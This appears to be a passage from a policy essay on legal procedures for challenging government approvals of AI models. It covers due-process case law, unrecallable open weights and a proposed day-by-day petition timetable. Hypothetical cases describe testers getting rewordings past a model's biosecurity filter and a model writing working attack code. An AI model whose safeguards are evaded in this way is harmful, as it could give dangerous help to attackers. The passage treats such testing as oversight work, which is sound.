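Approved access has harms that are easy to miss. The government used it for Mythos 5 and for the first weeks of GPT-5.6. De Mooy reports that roughly 100 organisations have such access, with no published criteria for choosing them, and warns that small firms and researchers will never be able to negotiate for it. A tribunal that orders approved access should publish the criteria and admit anyone who meets them.

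### What the Constitution requires

The government may not take away someone's licence without due process, which usually means notice and a fair chance to respond. The amount of process required depends on what the holder could lose, how likely a mistake is, how much extra procedures would reduce that risk, and how urgently the government needs to act.

The hearing can come after the suspension. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him first, but held that he was entitled to a prompt hearing afterwards. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court allowed regulators up to 90 days to hear and decide the case of a suspended bank official. A federal statute also requires an agency to give a licence holder written warning and a chance to comply before it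 starts to withdraw the licence, except in cases of wilful misconduct or danger to the public.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider the due-process risk to AI approvals negligible, but advise regulators to define exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. If an approval lasts only as long as its numbered findings hold, the developer can't claim a right to keep it after one fails, but would still have a right to argue that the finding is correct.

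Customers have weaker rights. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that residents of a nursing home had no constitutional right to a hearing before the government stopped funding care there, even though they might have to move. A hospital that had built its records system on a model would probably have no right to a hearing before the model was suspended. A petition law should therefore let major customers tell the panel how a suspension would affect them and, where the danger allows, give them time to switch to another model.

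### Weights that nobody can recall

All of this assumes that the developer runs the model on its own computers and can switch it off. If the developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone may have a copy. The July bill extends emergency orders to modified versions of a model, but the orders bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. They do not bind a stranger who downloaded the weights, and nobody could find every copy anyway.

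After release, a tribunal can still make the developer stop distributing the weights and warn the large companies that host them. That slows the spread but doesn't reverse it, so a challenge is most useful before release.

The law could therefore treat the publication of weights as a separate approval that takes effect only after 30 days. If someone filed a petition in that time and it passed a first check, the weights would stay private until the final decision, while the developer could still sell access to the model. This is close to an automatic stay, and a rival could abuse it, but an unnecessary delay would last a few months, while weights can't be recalled once they are published.

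### A timetable in days

For every other challenge, the following timetable would keep the separate showing of urgency. The numbers are a proposal, and no bill contains them.

| Step | Urgent petition | Ordinary petition |
|---|---|---|
| Petition reaches the developer and the regulator | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Tribunal's testers repeat the quickest test | Day 2 | Day 14 |
| Panel decides on a temporary restriction | Day 4 | None requested |
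| Developer's full answer | Day 10 | Day 21 |
| Panel decides whether to open a review and, in urgent cases, whether to keep the restriction | Day 14 | Day 30 |
| Tests and written evidence finish | Day 45 | Day 80 |
| Final decision after a hearing | Day 60 | Day 100 |
| Senate-confirmed official finishes any review of the decision | Day 75 | Day 120 |

Two days is enough for many tests, because testers can run attempts at the same time. Even the 40-hour attempts in the first Heron 4 petition would fit in that time. A petition that depended on a trial with human volunteers would need longer.

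De Mooy argues that when the government's time to review a model runs out, the model should go ahead by default. Temporary restrictions should likewise end if the panel misses the day 14 or day 60 deadline, although the case continues. If the deadline for deciding whether to open a review passes without a decision, the review should open, since a review burdens the developer much less than a suspension does.

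If Amazon had filed its report under this timetable on 11 June, testers could have compared Fable with weaker models by Saturday, and the panel would have decided on a restriction by Monday 15 June. The government acted on Friday 12 June. If its fears were justified, waiting for the panel would have left the public exposed for three more days, so the Secretary should keep an emergency power for dangers that can't wait until day 4.

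In the biosecurity group's petition against finding 7, on Heron 4's laboratory safeguards, the tribunal's testers would have their 41 full answers by day 2. Nobody would yet have scored them with the classified guide, so the developer could be right that they are useless. But the possible harm is severe and anyone could use the method at once, so on day 4 the panel would order the developer to block the whole topic for users who have not proved that they work at a recognised laboratory. Everyone else could use Heron 4 as before.

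The developer offers a new filter on day 10. The testers try 200 fresh rewordings and nine get past it, so on day 14 the panel opens the review and keeps the restriction. By day 45 the scorers have judged 30 of the original answers usable, and a better filter has stopped 300 new requests in a row. That supports a failure rate below 1 per cent, at least for the kinds of rewording the testers tried. On day 60 the panel sets aside finding 7, approves a new finding about the better filter, and lifts the restriction.

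Now suppose a shell company owned by an investment fund demands Heron 4's immediate suspension. It reports that the model wrote working attack code for a known software flaw in nine of 20 attempts. The company says this contradicts a finding that Heron 4 helps attackers no more than older models do, but it has not tested any older models. By day 2 the testers have given the same task to two older models, which succeed eight and 11 times. The panel refuses the restriction on day 4 and moves the petition to the ordinary timetable. The company offers nothing further, and on day 30 the panel declines to open a review.

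The developer has spent some staff time but has not lost a day of sales. An automatic stay would have cost it $150 million over those 30 days, at $5 million a day, and the petitioner would have paid about $52,000 at IPR's prices to cause that loss.
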